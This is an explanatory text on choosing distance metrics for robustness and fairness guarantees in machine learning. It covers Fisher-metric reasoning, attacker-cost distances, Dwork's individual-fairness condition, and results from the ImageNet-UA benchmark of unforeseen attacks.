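The proof for a finite number of outcomes starts with n equally likely ones. Renaming them must not change lengths, so the squared length must be a constant c_n times Σ(dp_i)². Splitting each outcome into k equal parts divides this sum by k but must also leave the length unchanged, so c_n must be proportional to n. Since p_i = 1/n, this gives the formula above. Any distribution with rational probabilities can be made uniform by splitting each outcome into a suitable number of equal parts, and continuity covers the remaining distributions.

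For a coin, adding up these lengths along the shortest path gives a distance of 0.020 between a 50% and a 51% chance of heads, but 0.083 between 1% and 2%. A larger distance means the two chances are easier to tell apart from data, and telling 50% from 51% takes about 17 times as many tosses as telling 1% from 2%.

The theorem applies only to very small changes, for which the KL and χ² divergences both agree with the Fisher metric up to a constant factor. For large changes the two divergences can differ enormously, as in the examples of rare reward errors, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over the other. It also doesn't determine which radius is safe.

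The requirement that renaming outcomes make no difference may be wrong for the task, because a distance that meets it cannot take into account how far apart the outcomes are. If a sensor is equally likely to read 21 or 90 degrees, moving 1% of the probability from 20 degrees to 21 counts as much as moving it to 90. Someone who cares about the size of the error would reject the requirement and use a Wasserstein distance.

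### Pricing the attacker's options

If the guarantee concerns an attacker, the distance can be the least amount of some resource, such as money or time, that the attacker needs to turn x into x′. This distance has natural units, and the radius is the attacker's budget. It obeys the triangle inequality, because the attacker can always go from x to z by way of y, but it need not be symmetric. For example, damaging a road sign takes less time and money than repairing it.

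Suppose a fraudster applying for a loan can open an extra bank account for $50 and forge a payslip for $200, but can't change the date of birth in a government register. With a budget of $250, the fraudster can open five accounts, or open one and forge one payslip. Measuring distance by the attacker's costs puts changes to different fields on one scale, which settles the earlier question of how to compare years of age with dollars of income. Two applications that differ in a field the attacker can't change are infinitely far apart. Traffic-aware smoothing for network connections uses the same idea.

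This approach can justify a distance very different from an L_p norm. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) mentions attackers who put patches on stop signs or wear altered glasses to fool face recognition. The size of the change to each pixel hardly matters to these attackers, but its location does. Online advertisers, another of the paper's examples, alter the pixels of their ads to defeat ad blockers. They switch to new methods when the blockers improve, so an estimate of what attackers can do may become outdated.

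Cost also doesn't determine whether a change affects the correct label. An applicant who pays off an old debt for $250 stays within the budget but is now a better borrower, and a good model should respond to that. The set of allowed changes must exclude changes like this one, or a robust model will have to ignore them.

### Fitting human judgement

When a guarantee is supposed to follow human judgement, the obvious way to choose a metric is to ask people how similar things are. LPIPS and DreamSim were built this way for images. This approach has problems even if nobody attacks the resulting network. In experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky, people tended to judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea, which no symmetric distance can reproduce. Judgements also depend on who is asked. Medin and colleagues describe a study in which beginners grouped physics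 problems by surface features, while experts grouped them by the principles needed to solve them.

Fairness is a case in which the human judgement is mostly about what ought to count. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) that a decision system should treat similar people similarly. Let M(x) be the probabilities of each decision for person x. Their condition is

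> D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every two people x and y,

where D is a distance between probability distributions, such as total variation, and d measures how different two people are for the task in question. This is a Lipschitz condition with constant 1. If two loan applicants are at distance 0.1, their chances of approval can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

The distance d determines what this guarantee requires. If d is at least 1 for any two different people, every system satisfies the condition, while if d is 0 for all pairs, only a system that treats everyone identically does. A distance that takes postcodes into account could permit a bank to treat two equally reliable borrowers differently because of where they live. Dwork and colleagues therefore required a distance specific to the task, and suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organization might provide it, rather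 than deriving it from the mathematics.

Later work has tried to learn the distance from people. Christina Ilvento's *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) relies on a human arbiter who can make fair judgements but can't write down a formula for them. Asking about every pair of people would take too long. If the arbiter instead compares everyone with one reference person r, the triangle inequality gives

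> |d(r, x) − d(r, y)| ≤ d(x, y).

For example, if x is at distance 0.2 from r and y is at distance 0.5, then x and y are at least 0.3 apart. The true distance could be larger, but using 0.3 is safe because it only makes the fairness condition stricter. The condition can be much too strict, since two very different people may be equally far from r. Adding reference people and keeping the largest lower bound reduces this problem.

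Such a method reproduces the arbiter's view of fairness, including any prejudice in it. Arbiters may also disagree, and averaging their answers does not show which of them is right.

### Testing against many distances

A designer who can't justify a single distance can check whether a model's robustness extends to other distances. Kang and colleagues built a benchmark for this called ImageNet-UA (for "unforeseen attacks"). It contains six attacks that designers are asked not to use in training. One makes L_1 changes, one warps the image, and one is a JPEG attack. The other three add fog, snow or striped noise, arranged to cause as many errors as possible.

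The attacks have different units, so the benchmark uses a relative score. For each attack, it adds up a model's accuracy at six attack sizes and expresses the total as a percentage of the sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training against that attack achieved at each size. A score of 100 means the model does as well as models trained against that attack. The last column of the table averages the scores for the six unforeseen attacks. Radii are in steps of 1/255, and the images come from ImageNet-100.

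| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | L_∞ score | L_2 score | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L_∞, radius 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L_∞, radius 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L_∞, radius 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L_2, radius 600 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L_2, radius 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Raising the L_∞ training radius from 4 to 16 improved the L_∞ score by 17 points but lowered the score for unforeseen attacks, which testing only in L_∞ would have missed. The results also give a reason to prefer L_2 for training on these images, since the best L_2 network scored 50.7 on the unforeseen attacks and no L_∞ network in the comparison scored above 42.3. Still, the L_2 network's score is only about half of what training for each attack achieves.

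In a later version of the paper, Kaufmann and colleagues designed eighteen new attacks outside the L_p family. They report that their score measures something different from existing measures of robustness, and that defences built around L_p training can be improved on.

A benchmark of this kind provides evidence about the attacks someone chose to include, but it doesn't provide a certificate. The average can also hide a serious weakness. A model that scored 100 on five attacks and 0 on the sixth would average 83, but a real attacker would use the sixth. For safety, the share of images that a model gets right under every attack is more informative, as in the tests of perceptual training.

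### What a guarantee should report

Readers can judge a guarantee only if they can tell what its distance covers. A report should therefore state:

- **The distance**, including any network, kernel, ground cost or weights inside it, and why it suits the task. For a distance between rewards, this includes the environment and γ.
- **The radius**, preferably with results for a range of radii, as in a robustness curve.
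- **The units**, such as whether colour values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255.
- **Evidence that labels are preserved.** People should label altered inputs from inside the ball, including some that were altered deliberately to change the label.
- **Results under at least one rival distance**, at a radius that the main guarantee doesn't already imply.

Jiang and colleagues met the last of these requirements by certifying the same CIFAR-10 networks in three norms. Bartoldson and colleagues collected evidence on labels by having people and GPT-4 rate attacked images.
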